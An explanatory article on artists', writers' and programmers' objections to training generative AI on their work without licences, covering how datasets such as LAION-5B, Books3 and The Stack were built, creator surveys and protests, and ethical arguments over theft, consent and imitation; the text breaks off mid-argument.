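# Creators' objections to unlicensed training of generative AI on art, text and code

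## How web-scraped art, text and code became training data

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, pictures or computer code on request. Developers train it by running a huge collection of existing works, called a corpus, through a procedure that adjusts the software until it can imitate the patterns in them. Companies and volunteer groups assembled the early corpora largely from the open web and pirated books, and they sought permission from almost none of the people whose works they copied. Artists, writers and programmers objected, which has led to lawsuits, licensing deals and software that alters images to spoil training. Developers reply that training on a work is lawful and is more like reading it than reprinting it.

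Much of the argument is about copyright, which arises automatically when someone records an original work, whether in a sketchbook or a saved file. In nearly every country the author need not register the work or add a notice. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, brushstrokes or lines of code, but not ideas, facts or styles. An illustrator who draws foxes in loose ink has copyright in each drawing, but not in the style or the idea of drawing foxes. Anyone else who wants to copy a protected work needs permission, called a licence, often with conditions such as payment or credit, unless an exception applies. American courts apply fair use, which weighs four factors, while the European Union and Japan have statutes that allow some copying for automated analysis. These rules still apply when a work is posted online. Developers often call their data "publicly available",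 but the U.S. Copyright Office warns in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that the phrase may mean only that a work is on the internet.

### What training does with a work

Underneath, a generative model is a very long mathematical formula. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out random.

To train on text, a developer splits each work into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. A program then gives the model the start of a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. The U.S. Copyright Office uses a line from *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. After "There are few", the correct next word is "people", so the program adjusts the model's weights to make "people" slightly more likely there, then moves on to the next token. Another book contains "There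 are few sights sadder", so training on it changes the weights differently. After a great many such adjustments, the model can continue sentences that nobody has written before. The developer keeps the weights and no longer needs the books, though models can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

In this exercise the text supplies both the question and the answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand and almost any text will do. Models improved steadily as developers trained them on more of it. In 2022 Google researchers beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests by training a smaller model on far more text. Their training data contained over two billion documents, including four million books that made up about a fifth of the total by size.

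Many image generators instead learn to predict noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. A model that can predict noise can also remove it, so repeating the process from pure noise and a caption produces a new picture. Stable Diffusion, the image generator at the centre of the early lawsuits, uses a version from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that needs less computation because it adds the noise to a compressed form of the picture. Pictures without accompanying text are of little use for this training, which shaped how developers collected art.

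### An illustration

When an illustrator posts a drawing of a fox on a portfolio page, the page's code contains an image tag with the file's address and perhaps alt-text, a short description that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors.

Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008, publishes a free snapshot roughly every month. By 2025 its archive held more than 250 billion pages, and by its own account it supplied 82 percent of the raw tokens used to train GPT-3. Its crawler saves each page's code, including the address and alt-text of any drawing on the page.

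*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION, a German non-profit, searched Common Crawl's files for image tags with alt-text and downloaded the pictures. LAION discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. It scored the rest with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. It then removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This filter removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions.

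LAION published the web address of each image in LAION-5B, not the image itself. Each entry also includes the caption, the image's dimensions, its CLIP score, and estimates of how likely it is to be pornographic or to carry a watermark. Artists use watermarks to claim ownership, but people who curate image datasets mainly see them as blemishes that they would rather not teach a model to reproduce.

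LAION-5B contains a link to the illustrator's picture of a fox, not the picture itself. But LAION copied the picture to score how well it matched its caption, and anyone who trains on the dataset has to download it again from wherever the illustrator posted it. Stable Diffusion's makers used the English portion, a high-resolution subset, and a subset that another model had selected as aesthetically pleasing. Filters that select for accurate captions and attractive images presumably favour professional work, although Schuhmann and colleagues do not test this.

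### A novel

A novel in print rarely sits on an open web page. Its usual route into the early corpora went through piracy.

One such route began at Bibliotik, a private site whose members exchanged books through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. In 2020 Shawn Presser, a programmer, released a copy of its contents under the name Books3. The Copyright Office counts 196,640 books in it. EleutherAI, a research collective, then made Books3 one of the 22 parts of the Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus of English text that also includes Wikipedia, court opinions, medical papers, YouTube subtitles and a filtered slice of Common Crawl. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain that books are invaluable for teaching a model to follow long contexts and tell coherent stories. The average Books3 file is 538 kibibytes, compared with about 4 for a page from the Common Crawl slice. The researchers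 also gave extra weight to the parts they valued, so one full pass over the Pile goes through each book one and a half times.

A typical Books3 title comes to roughly 160,000 tokens at the Pile's average rate of tokens per byte. The training program splits these into sequences of fixed length (512 tokens in the first GPT model, far more today) and processes them as described above. Developers often strip repetitive text before training, which can remove a work's copyright management information, including the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms. Meta has stated in court that it removed such information from its training data along with other repetitive text, and called this standard practice in the industry.

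Books3 was small compared with shadow libraries, websites such as Library Genesis that distribute pirated copies of books and papers. The Copyright Office reported in 2025 that some developers had also used these libraries. That year, a federal judge in California found fair use for the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not for the copies it had downloaded from such libraries.

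### A code repository

Programmers who publish a repository (a project's files) on GitHub usually want others to read it, and many attach a licence. A permissive licence such as MIT requires little more than keeping the author's copyright notice. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms.

In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories to train Codex, whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the company removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. All the filters listed in the paper concern quality rather than licences, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about the licensing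 of the files.

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe building an open dataset of source code for BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. They collected 220.92 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and downloaded 137.36 million of the repositories. Only about a tenth of the nearly 52 billion files were unique. A licence detector found no licence in more than 80 percent of the repositories.

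For the Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues kept only permissively licensed code, 3.1 terabytes in 30 languages. They left out copyleft code because its advocates had objected that models trained on it, and the models' outputs, would breach the licence terms. A later release grew to 6.4 terabytes. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their filter, which accepted a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence. A GPL file wrongly copied into an MIT-licensed project could therefore enter the dataset. Developers could search the Stack for their own code and ask for its removal. Nine had done so by the first deadline, in October 2022, according to *SantaCoder* (2023).

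In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe building the second version of The Stack from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. It contains more than 900 billion tokens and, unlike the first version, includes files with no licence alongside permissively licensed ones. They still excluded copyleft code, citing uncertainty about that community's wishes and the small amount of code at stake. The dataset therefore includes unlicensed code, for which programmers have legally granted almost no rights, but excludes code whose authors allowed reuse on conditions. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), a study of the corpus's licensing and security problems, still lists "permissive licensing" among the reasons for its popularity.

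### Why developers did not ask

Collecting images was much easier than asking their owners for permission. LAION used about 300 small rented computers, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, collecting 50 billion images would take roughly four to six months. Finding out who owns each image cannot be automated in the same way.

Ownership of scraped work is hard to establish. *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Knowing Machines' exploration of LAION's contents, includes the cover of the rock album *Frampton Comes Alive!* with a label crediting the copyright to Ticketmaster, though the photographer, Richard E. Allen, owns it. Another photograph is labeled copyright-free, and nothing in the entry allows anyone to check. Gao and colleagues likewise lacked the information to tell which individual text documents in the Pile were under copyright.

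Developers also believed that their use was legal. Gao and colleagues argue that theirs is non-commercial, and that it is transformative because a training corpus and the original novels cannot substitute for each other. They also argue that copying whole books is justified because a model needs the full text to learn long-range connections. Some of these arguments remain reasonable, but the claim that non-commercial use is fair more or less by default goes too far, since American courts treat it as one factor among several.

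*The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling* was more candid about consent than most. It graded every part of the dataset on whether it was public, whether its collection respected the host's terms of service, and whether the text's authors had agreed, counting doubtful cases as refusals. Books3 passed only the test of being public, and even that was generous, since the paper's own definition excludes material available only by torrent. Presser had made the copy easy to get by then, which may explain the grade. For the parts that failed on both terms and consent, the paper argued that including them added little harm because the works were already circulating. That would be a fair answer to concerns about one more pirated copy, but it doesn't address many novelists' worry about what the model can do afterwards.

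OpenAI has claimed that generative AI is "impossible" without copyrighted content, according to Information Age's *Copyright agency poised to stop genAI's fair use free ride*. Read literally, this is close to true, because nearly everything recent is under copyright, including works whose owners have licensed them freely. The relevant question is whether developers can manage with works they have permission to use, and there is some evidence that they can. Researchers at Cornell trained an image generator, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let creators allow reuse in advance. They reported quality comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3 percent of its data. Kocetkov and colleagues matched the published scores of Codex with small models trained only on permissively licensed code, but the same small models did much better when they added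 code under every kind of licence and code with none. Using only permitted works therefore did not rule out a working product, but it reduced performance, which gave competing companies a strong reason not to limit themselves to those works.

### The data-laundering charge

Critics saw the non-commercial status of LAION and EleutherAI as part of the problem. In the widely read essay *AI Data Laundering*, Andy Baio (2022) argued that companies escape accountability and possible liability by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. Baio thought it unclear whether training on copyrighted works infringes at all, but expected a claim to be harder to win when the collection and training took place in a non-commercial setting. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, told the Copyright Office more bluntly that companies pay research bodies to build datasets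 "under the guise" of non-commercial work and then build products on the results.

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was among LAION's funders. Law360's *AI Models' Link to Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* reports that artists suing the company have raised the funding as an issue. *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts LAION, a volunteer effort "on a shoestring budget", with Stability AI, a customer seeking a $4 billion valuation.

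LAION's defenders point out that Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to break the hold of a few industrial laboratories, which trained on billions of image-text pairs without releasing them. The team recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed products without careful study. Defenders also argue that company funding does not prove the research purpose was a sham. The Digital Media Licensing Association, a critic of unlicensed scraping, told the Copyright Office that funding from for-profit developers should make no significant difference, because technology companies pay for so much research.

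Because the training data was open, artists could also search it. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Simon Willison describes the public search engine he built with Baio in 2022. It covered 12,096,835 images, about half a percent of the 2.3 billion used in the first training run, and let artists and reporters see some of what the data contained. The tool closed in December 2023, the same month LAION withdrew its datasets after researchers found that they included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version in 2024.

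The Copyright Office would judge separately whether each act (building the corpus, copying it for training, distributing the weights) serves a commercial purpose, with money passing between the parties as evidence. It would not rely on labels, because a non-profit can act commercially and a company can do non-commercial research. On this approach, a company mostly gains no protection from using a dataset that a research body built. The research body's good purpose might excuse its own copying, and a Hamburg court did dismiss a photographer's claim against LAION in 2024. But that purpose would not excuse a company that later uses the list of links to download the pictures itself. Similarly, the legal argument made by the Pile's creators relies partly on a non-commercial purpose, which a business training on the Pile could not claim.

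### Collection in 2025 and 2026

Developers now collect training data from more sources and disclose less about it. The Copyright Office's 2025 survey of methods still starts with scraping and Common Crawl, and includes software that downloads millions of videos or subtitle files from YouTube. Companies also train on what their own users write. OpenAI uses people's conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out, and Meta uses data from Facebook. Developers also license material from publishers, intermediaries and specialist data suppliers. Apple trained one family of models first on bulk web text, then on better, longer and licensed documents.

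The quality of training data has come to matter more, and Apple's researchers found that it affected results much more than quantity did. According to one 2024 projection, developers will use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some now generate artificial text for training, although models trained repeatedly on their own output can end up producing nonsense. Older corpora are also still in use. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a survey published in November 2025, describes The Stack v2 as the current industry standard for training on code.

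Finding out what a particular commercial model was trained on is much harder. Lozhkov and colleagues observed in 2024 that OpenAI and Google did not disclose how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini, and that firms such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek released the weights of some models but not the training data, which left creators unable to tell whether their work had been used. A few open projects, such as BigCode, publish everything. For the rest, most public information comes from leaks, court filings and answers to regulators. In 2024, leaked documents showed how Nvidia and the video company Runway had collected YouTube footage. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but this is much less detailed than a list that illustrators could search for their own work.

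## What artists, writers and programmers object to

In September 2022 the start-up Spawning opened Have I Been Trained?, a website where artists could search LAION-5B for their own pictures. The Atlantic published a similar tool for Books3 in September 2023 and one for Library Genesis in March 2025. Many creators learned from these tools that their work was in one of these collections. Liang, Barrington and colleagues surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024 for *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (2025), and only 13 percent were certain that developers had trained on their books. Between February and May 2025, 59 percent of 258 British novelists said they knew their work had been used this way, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. The two groups differ in other ways, but Liang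 and colleagues thought that answers might change once authors could search Library Genesis.

Creators who find their work in a training corpus object for different reasons. Some object that nobody asked, credited or paid them. Others object that a model can imitate their style when a user types their name, or that its output competes with their work. People who share work freely within a community often object that developers ignored the community's rules. A remedy for one complaint can leave the others unresolved. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books pays about $3,100 a title. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider this small compensation for a large and continuing threat.

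### Consent, credit and payment

Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase "consent, credit, compensation" in 2017, in connection with the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. Artists later used it against AI companies. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues asked seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers what they would want from consent, credit and compensation in practice. The researchers recruited these 20 people through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr, and interviewed each for about an hour.

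All 20 creators wanted payment if a developer trained on their work, and almost all wanted the developer to ask first. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but expected to be much more reluctant if the tools could learn enough from the code to threaten future jobs. Permission given once, at the start, would not cover that change of mind. Employees also doubted that they could refuse. Another engineer, whose company owned the code, said "we can't really tell them they can't use our code".

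The interviewees disagreed more about credit. Some wanted it, while others thought they were too little known for it to matter or felt that it belonged to their employer. Some didn't want their names attached to whatever users might generate, such as a far-right group's images, in one designer's example. Academics seem to care more about credit, perhaps because citations build their careers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on responses from more than 850 academic book authors, most of whom did not oppose generative AI but strongly favoured consent, attribution and compensation as conditions for using their work.

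Many of the employees Kyi and colleagues interviewed thought their salary was enough payment for training on their work while they stayed in the job. They felt differently about personal projects, and no payment would have made training on some of these acceptable. Twelve of the 20 interviewees worked for companies, which probably made the group more willing than self-employed illustrators or novelists to accept that somebody else controls the work.

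### Imitation and competition

Illustrators faced the problem of AI imitating their styles early. By September 2022, the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, appeared in about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts on Lexica, a site that collects them. Rutkowski found that a web search for his name brought up pictures he had not made. Because copyright does not protect style, his complaint is closer to one about impersonation than copying.

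Artists disagree about who should own AI-generated pictures that imitate their style. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 artists about pictures that another person had generated recognisably in the respondent's own style. About 41 percent thought the imitated artist should own such a picture, 39 percent the user and 27 percent the model's developer, and respondents could agree with more than one answer. Imitation also affects novelists, some of whom told the Cambridge researchers that they had found books on Amazon under their names that they had not written.

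Creators also object to competition from AI, even when its output copies none of their sentences and uses no one's name. In The Stage's *On the brink*, Paul W Fleming, who leads the British performers' union Equity, calls it "particularly galling" that AI outputs compete with the people whose work or likeness they draw on. Two-thirds of the Cambridge respondents thought AI was an extreme threat to romance writers. A developer that licensed every book in its corpus would have paid for them but would still produce a rival to those writers. Opinion surveys cannot establish whether creators have lost income.

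### Work shared under a community's rules

Most fan-fiction writers earn nothing from their stories, so a complaint about lost fees rarely applies to them. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. About half took part in fan communities, and only one earned a living mainly from art. Many made art as gifts, or to find friends and work out who they were.

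One fan artist compared scraping to "tracing" another artist's drawing without consent or credit, which the fan art community condemns. The community accepts drawing over a "base", a template published for that purpose. Both drawings are publicly available, but their makers expected others to use them differently. Developers who defend scraping because the material was public leave out this distinction.

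Some fan-fiction writers now ask at the top of a story that nobody use it for AI training. Others have taken stories down, or written explicit ones to contaminate the training data. One of the artists interviewed stopped posting art online and did not trust developers to respect an opt-out, which lets them use a work unless its owner objects. Several thought a model trained with consent would be more ethical, but one still worried that it might make pictures that demean people.

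The recruitment notice for these interviews invited people with both positive and negative attitudes, but mostly critics replied, and the researchers then chose to study the reasons for their refusal. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why some artists object, but not of how many do.

Open-source programmers already let anyone copy their code, so their objection is about the conditions they attached, such as the MIT licence's notice requirement or the GPL's copyleft terms. If a coding assistant reproduces such code without the notice or the licence, its users cannot tell that those conditions exist. In June 2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, urged developers to leave GitHub, partly because of how the company had built Copilot.

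The seven programmers whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed had a different relation to their code because their employers generally owned it. Researchers have questioned far fewer programmers than artists or authors about training, so it is hard to say how many open-source developers share the Conservancy's anger. The handful of early removal requests to The Stack is weak evidence of their views, since few programmers had probably heard of the dataset.

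### Protests

The first large protest came in December 2022 on ArtStation, a site where illustrators and game artists show their portfolios. Members who had noticed AI-generated pictures among its featured work posted copies of an image reading "No to AI generated images" until it filled the front page. A month later three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued the companies behind several image generators.

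In July 2023 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, published an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. More than 10,000 writers signed the letter, which asked the companies to obtain consent, give credit and pay fairly for past and future use of their work. Hollywood's writers and actors also went on strike that year, partly over the use of AI.

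In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its view that training is fair use, published a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people behind the works. More than 10,000 people signed it at launch, including musicians, actors and novelists. The statement was narrower than the Guild's letter and did not cover credit or style, which may have helped people with different complaints to sign it. Protest has continued, and visitors to the London Book Fair in March 2026 received an anthology called *Don't Steal This Book* (Currier, 2026).

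### What artists say in surveys

The survey by Lovato and colleagues ran from March to September 2023. They recruited roughly half the respondents through social media, flyers, email and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the answers of the 252 respondents who were practising artists in the United States. Of these, 81 percent wanted developers to disclose their training data, 61 percent saw AI as a threat to art workers and 46 percent saw it as a positive development for art. Fifty-five artists saw it as both a threat to art workers and a positive development for art. The artists combined their opinions on threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and payment in 137 different ways, and only 7 percent held the most common combination.

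Views on payment also varied. In the full sample, 23 percent did not need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either, and 18 percent would have donated their art for training. Another 12 percent wanted a flat fee, and 11 percent wanted a share of the developer's profits. Lovato and colleagues conclude that artists do not reject training wholesale. That may be right, but the listed answers did not include a plain refusal. The closest, discomfort with every option, drew 9 percent. Among the Australian authors, who could refuse outright, 79 percent did.

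A more recent survey found far more hostility. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at a convention or through trusted artists, and 343 online after asking for evidence such as a portfolio. About 99 percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent of them strongly, and 80 percent felt they competed with it. One illustrator had tried Midjourney and another generator, but stopped on learning that their makers had taken art without permission.

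Opinion may have hardened between 2023 and 2026, but the two surveys' samples differ too much to show it. Jiang, an illustrator and researcher, shared the invitation through a personal network, and according to the paper, a survey about workplace effects probably attracted people with strong complaints. The earlier survey used a panel open to anyone who identified as an artist or worked in an arts-related field.

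Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed the same 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*. The painters' average approval of using generative AI in creative work, on a 0–10 scale, fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 8.1 in 2024 before dipping to 7.6 in 2025. As they adopted AI, they worried less that it would shrink the market for their work. But their agreement that the copyright and authorship of AI-generated works need clarifying rose from 7.8 to 9.6.

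That question concerns who owns the output, so the rise isn't direct evidence of growing objection to training. The group was also tiny, and only 13 painters gave data in all five years. Those who dropped out may well have liked AI less. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports from the interviews that painters used AI for backgrounds, references and rough drafts for clients, but concerns about copyright, authorship and the value of creative labour still limited what they would delegate. Some never accepted it, and some who had talked about efficiency in 2023 were talking about exploitation by 2025.

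### What authors say in surveys

The largest survey of writers comes from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British body that collects fees for writers. ALCS's *Only 7% of authors have given permission for AI to be trained* reports answers that 13,574 members gave between June and August 2024. Of these members, 77 percent did not know whether anyone had trained AI on their work. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, they did not necessarily oppose training if they had given permission (91 percent), were paid fairly (96 percent) and were properly credited (87 percent). About 81 percent would welcome a collective licence, a single licence sold on behalf of many rights holders.

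This seems to conflict with the Australian result, where 79 percent would refuse to let developers train on their existing works even for money. The results probably differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A writer can believe that permission and payment would make training fair and still turn down the offer. Membership also matters because, as Self-Publishing Advice points out, ALCS exists to collect licence fees, so the members who answer its surveys are likely to be interested in those fees. A sample of 13,574 does not remove that bias. Among the Australians who would accept money, half wanted at least $1,000 per work, so even willing authors may expect more than developers want to pay.

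In the Cambridge survey, 93 percent of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out if Britain let developers use any work whose author had not objected. Of all 332 respondents, who included agents and publishing staff, about 86 percent preferred an opt-in system, which would require developers to get permission first. Almost half the novelists wanted a writers' union or other industry body to handle licensing for them. Four-fifths of the respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society. A third of the novelists used it themselves, mainly for tasks such as looking up information, but 97 percent felt extremely negative about AI writing whole novels.

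### Creators who accept training

Few authors in these surveys defend unpaid training, and only 4 percent of the Australians thought it fair. Those who do defend it often argue from their own practice. Arts Law's *Answering the AI Question* quotes one respondent to an Australian arts survey who reasoned that artists have always drawn on each other's work and that AI output rarely copies a whole piece. The respondent concluded that nobody needs payment for a small influence as long as the process is transparent. In the same survey, 75 percent thought creators should be compensated.

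Some authors also fear that a victory for the objectors would harm writing. The Authors Alliance, an American group, supports fair use because authors build on existing copyrighted works. In autumn 2026 it filed a brief in the litigation against OpenAI opposing the theory of market dilution, which holds that a flood of machine-made works can harm human authors even if it copies none of their work. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes the brief's warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". On this view, if a court accepted dilution against AI companies, it could later be applied to human authors who learn from others and then compete with them.

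*Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a proposal by the economist Joshua Gans, several of whose books were in Books3, to let developers train on anything without permission and let creators recover lost profits once their losses passed a threshold. Brinsa objects that a novelist whose income has collapsed would first have to pay an expert to prove that AI caused it.

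## Is training on published work a wrong? The arguments for and against

Gans's proposal treats unlicensed training as acceptable so long as creators can recover any losses it causes them. Many creators think it wrongs them even if they lose nothing, while many developers think it wrongs nobody. Courts can't settle that disagreement, because a finding of fair use means only that the law allows the copying, and a lawful act can still be wrong. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, criticises public debate for treating "unethical" and "illegal" as if they meant the same thing.

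Suppose a developer trains an image generator on 500 drawings by the illustrator who draws foxes in loose ink, without asking her, and her name then becomes a popular prompt, as Greg Rutkowski's did. Her supporters might accuse the developer of theft, exploitation, disrespect or acting without her consent, and each accusation has different premises.

### Theft of labour

On the television programme *60 Minutes*, the artist Molly Crabapple called generative AI "the greatest art heist in history". Bonner (2026), in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, objects that theft means taking property away from its owner, and the illustrator still has all her drawings. The philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, agrees that nobody has carried off any art. Goetze also sets aside plagiarism, because generators rarely reproduce a whole picture and because human beginners imitate other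 artists too. What remains is theft of labour. One digital artist had compared developers to people who build robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. Goetze develops this into an argument based on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

1. People own their labour, so they own what they make with it from materials they are free to use.
2. The illustrator made her drawings with her own labour, from ideas and techniques that nobody owns.
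3. So she owns the drawings.
4. Building a product from what someone owns, without permission, is a kind of theft.
5. The developer built its generator partly from her drawings, without permission.
6. So the developer committed a kind of theft.

Premise 4 covers too much, because an art student who copies the illustrator's foxes for practice and later sells fox pictures also builds a product from what the illustrator owns. Goetze accepts that calling this theft would be absurd. *AI Art is Theft* answers that theft is the use of someone's property without consent, and that artists accept learning by other artists but never accepted training. The argument then depends on consent, and labour adds little to it. The wheat comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the farmer has less wheat to sell after the robots leave, while the illustrator can still sell prints of every drawing.

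### Exploitation

Karl Marx thought that employers exploit workers by paying them less than the full value of their labour. Goetze points out that illustrators never sold their labour to AI developers at all, so the complaint needs a different form:

1. The developer profits from a product built on the illustrator's work.
2. She had no realistic way to refuse.
3. The product competes with her for commissions.
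4. It is wrong to profit from people who cannot refuse and then leave them worse off.
5. So the developer wrongs her.

A defender of the developer could deny premise 2, since nobody forced the artist to put her drawings online and clients found her because she did. But she could refuse only a use she knew about, and most artists learned about training corpora after the generators appeared. Even now, refusing is difficult. Bozenhard notes in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) that Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007 and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who leaves Instagram gives up much of her audience. A famous painter with a gallery could perhaps do without that audience, but most working illustrators could not.

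Premise 3 is a claim about the market, and competition alone is not a wrong, even when it puts people out of work, as power looms did to weavers. Unlike the looms' makers, though, the generator's makers needed the illustrator's drawings to build her competitor and gave her nothing for them. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, calls this a free-rider complaint. Free riding is often harmless. A café beside a popular theatre profits from its audiences without paying for the plays, and few people mind, partly because the café takes no audience away. Free riding is harder to excuse when a generator replaces the people whose work it was trained on.

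Goetze adds an argument based on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators appear to fail this test because they move income from artists to large technology companies. But Rawls was concerned with the whole of society, and some people who gain from cheap pictures are poorer than the artists and could never have paid for a commission. The argument would need much more evidence about who gains and who loses.

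### Consent

The consent argument is about what publishing a work permits:

1. Publishing a work permits some uses of it but not all.
2. It permits the uses that people who share such work generally expect and accept.
3. Illustrators expected people to look at their pictures and learn from them, but not to train image generators on them.
4. Any other use needs the maker's explicit permission.
5. The developer did not ask for it.
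6. So the developer wronged the illustrator.

Goetze compares her to people who give Facebook personal details to keep in touch with friends, not to help advertisers. But premise 4 is too strict for published work. Search engines copied the open web to index it, and linguists count words in novels whose authors never imagined that use. Few people think either needed permission. However, a search engine sends people to the illustrator's portfolio, while a generator gives them a reason not to visit it. A narrower premise therefore seems more defensible, namely that an unexpected use needs permission when it harms the people whose work it depends on. This premise covers the fox drawings, but it makes the need for consent depend partly on harm.

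Premise 2 also needs care because expectations change. Illustrators who post drawings in 2026 know that companies may scrape them. If expectation were enough, developers could gain permission just by scraping until nobody was surprised. Acceptance has to count as well, and there is little of it. In the survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90 percent of the public and 64 percent of AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent.

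Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always* that a creator who agrees once to training agrees to every later use of the model. Developers can also train new models on the old one's output, and then they no longer need the original work. The researchers, who work at Sony AI, propose checking consent each time a user makes a request, so that a musician could allow one use of a song and refuse another.

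The philosopher James McIntyre has proposed a different basis for refusal. He argues that a website's owner may ban training crawlers and still admit readers, just as a gallery may ban photography and still let visitors look. Bozenhard objects that this gives the right to the gallery or platform, not the artist, and that few artists can get either to negotiate with them.

### Imitation by name

For some artists the worst part is seeing strangers type their names into a generator. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists who sued the image companies, said of the data taken from her, "It feels like my identity." Goetze connects remarks like this to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should never treat each other merely as tools:

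1. The illustrator's name and manner identify her to the public.
2. The developer's product lets anyone use her name to get pictures in her manner.
3. Offering this without asking her treats her merely as a means to the developer's ends.
4. Treating a person merely as a means is wrong even if she loses no money.
5. So the developer wrongs her.

Human illustrators also offer work in other people's styles, and editors ask for it, so premise 3 cannot rest on imitation alone. The developer may say that it never singled her out, because the model linked her name to her drawings only through their captions. That excuse is reasonable at release but weak once she complains. According to Goetze, Stability AI stopped its generator from imitating Rutkowski only after the artist objected publicly.

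Imitation can also make artists appear to say things they never said. Before image generators could mimic Sarah Andersen's style, far-right trolls edited her webcomics to add racist messages, and she had to tell readers that she had not made the altered versions. A generator that draws in her style would make such campaigns much easier.

Many countries give authors moral rights, such as the right to be credited and to object to distortion of their work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that none of the laws and policy documents it examined apply these rights to training data. Catanzaro, a legal scholar, argues that copyright should focus on moral rights because cheap automated work weakens its older aim of encouraging artists through profit.

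The argument from imitation applies to fewer people than the other arguments do, because most of the people who made the images LAION-5B links to are too little known for anyone to use their names in prompts.

### Learning without permission

In mid-2025 President Trump dismissed the idea of paying for every work by comparing training to reading a book, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, makes a similar case for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: anyone with legal access to information may "read it, analyze it, and build on it". Put as an argument:

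1. People may learn from published work without permission, and may then compete with its makers.
2. Training a model is a form of learning.
3. What people may do themselves, companies may do with machines.
4. So developers may train models on published work without permission.

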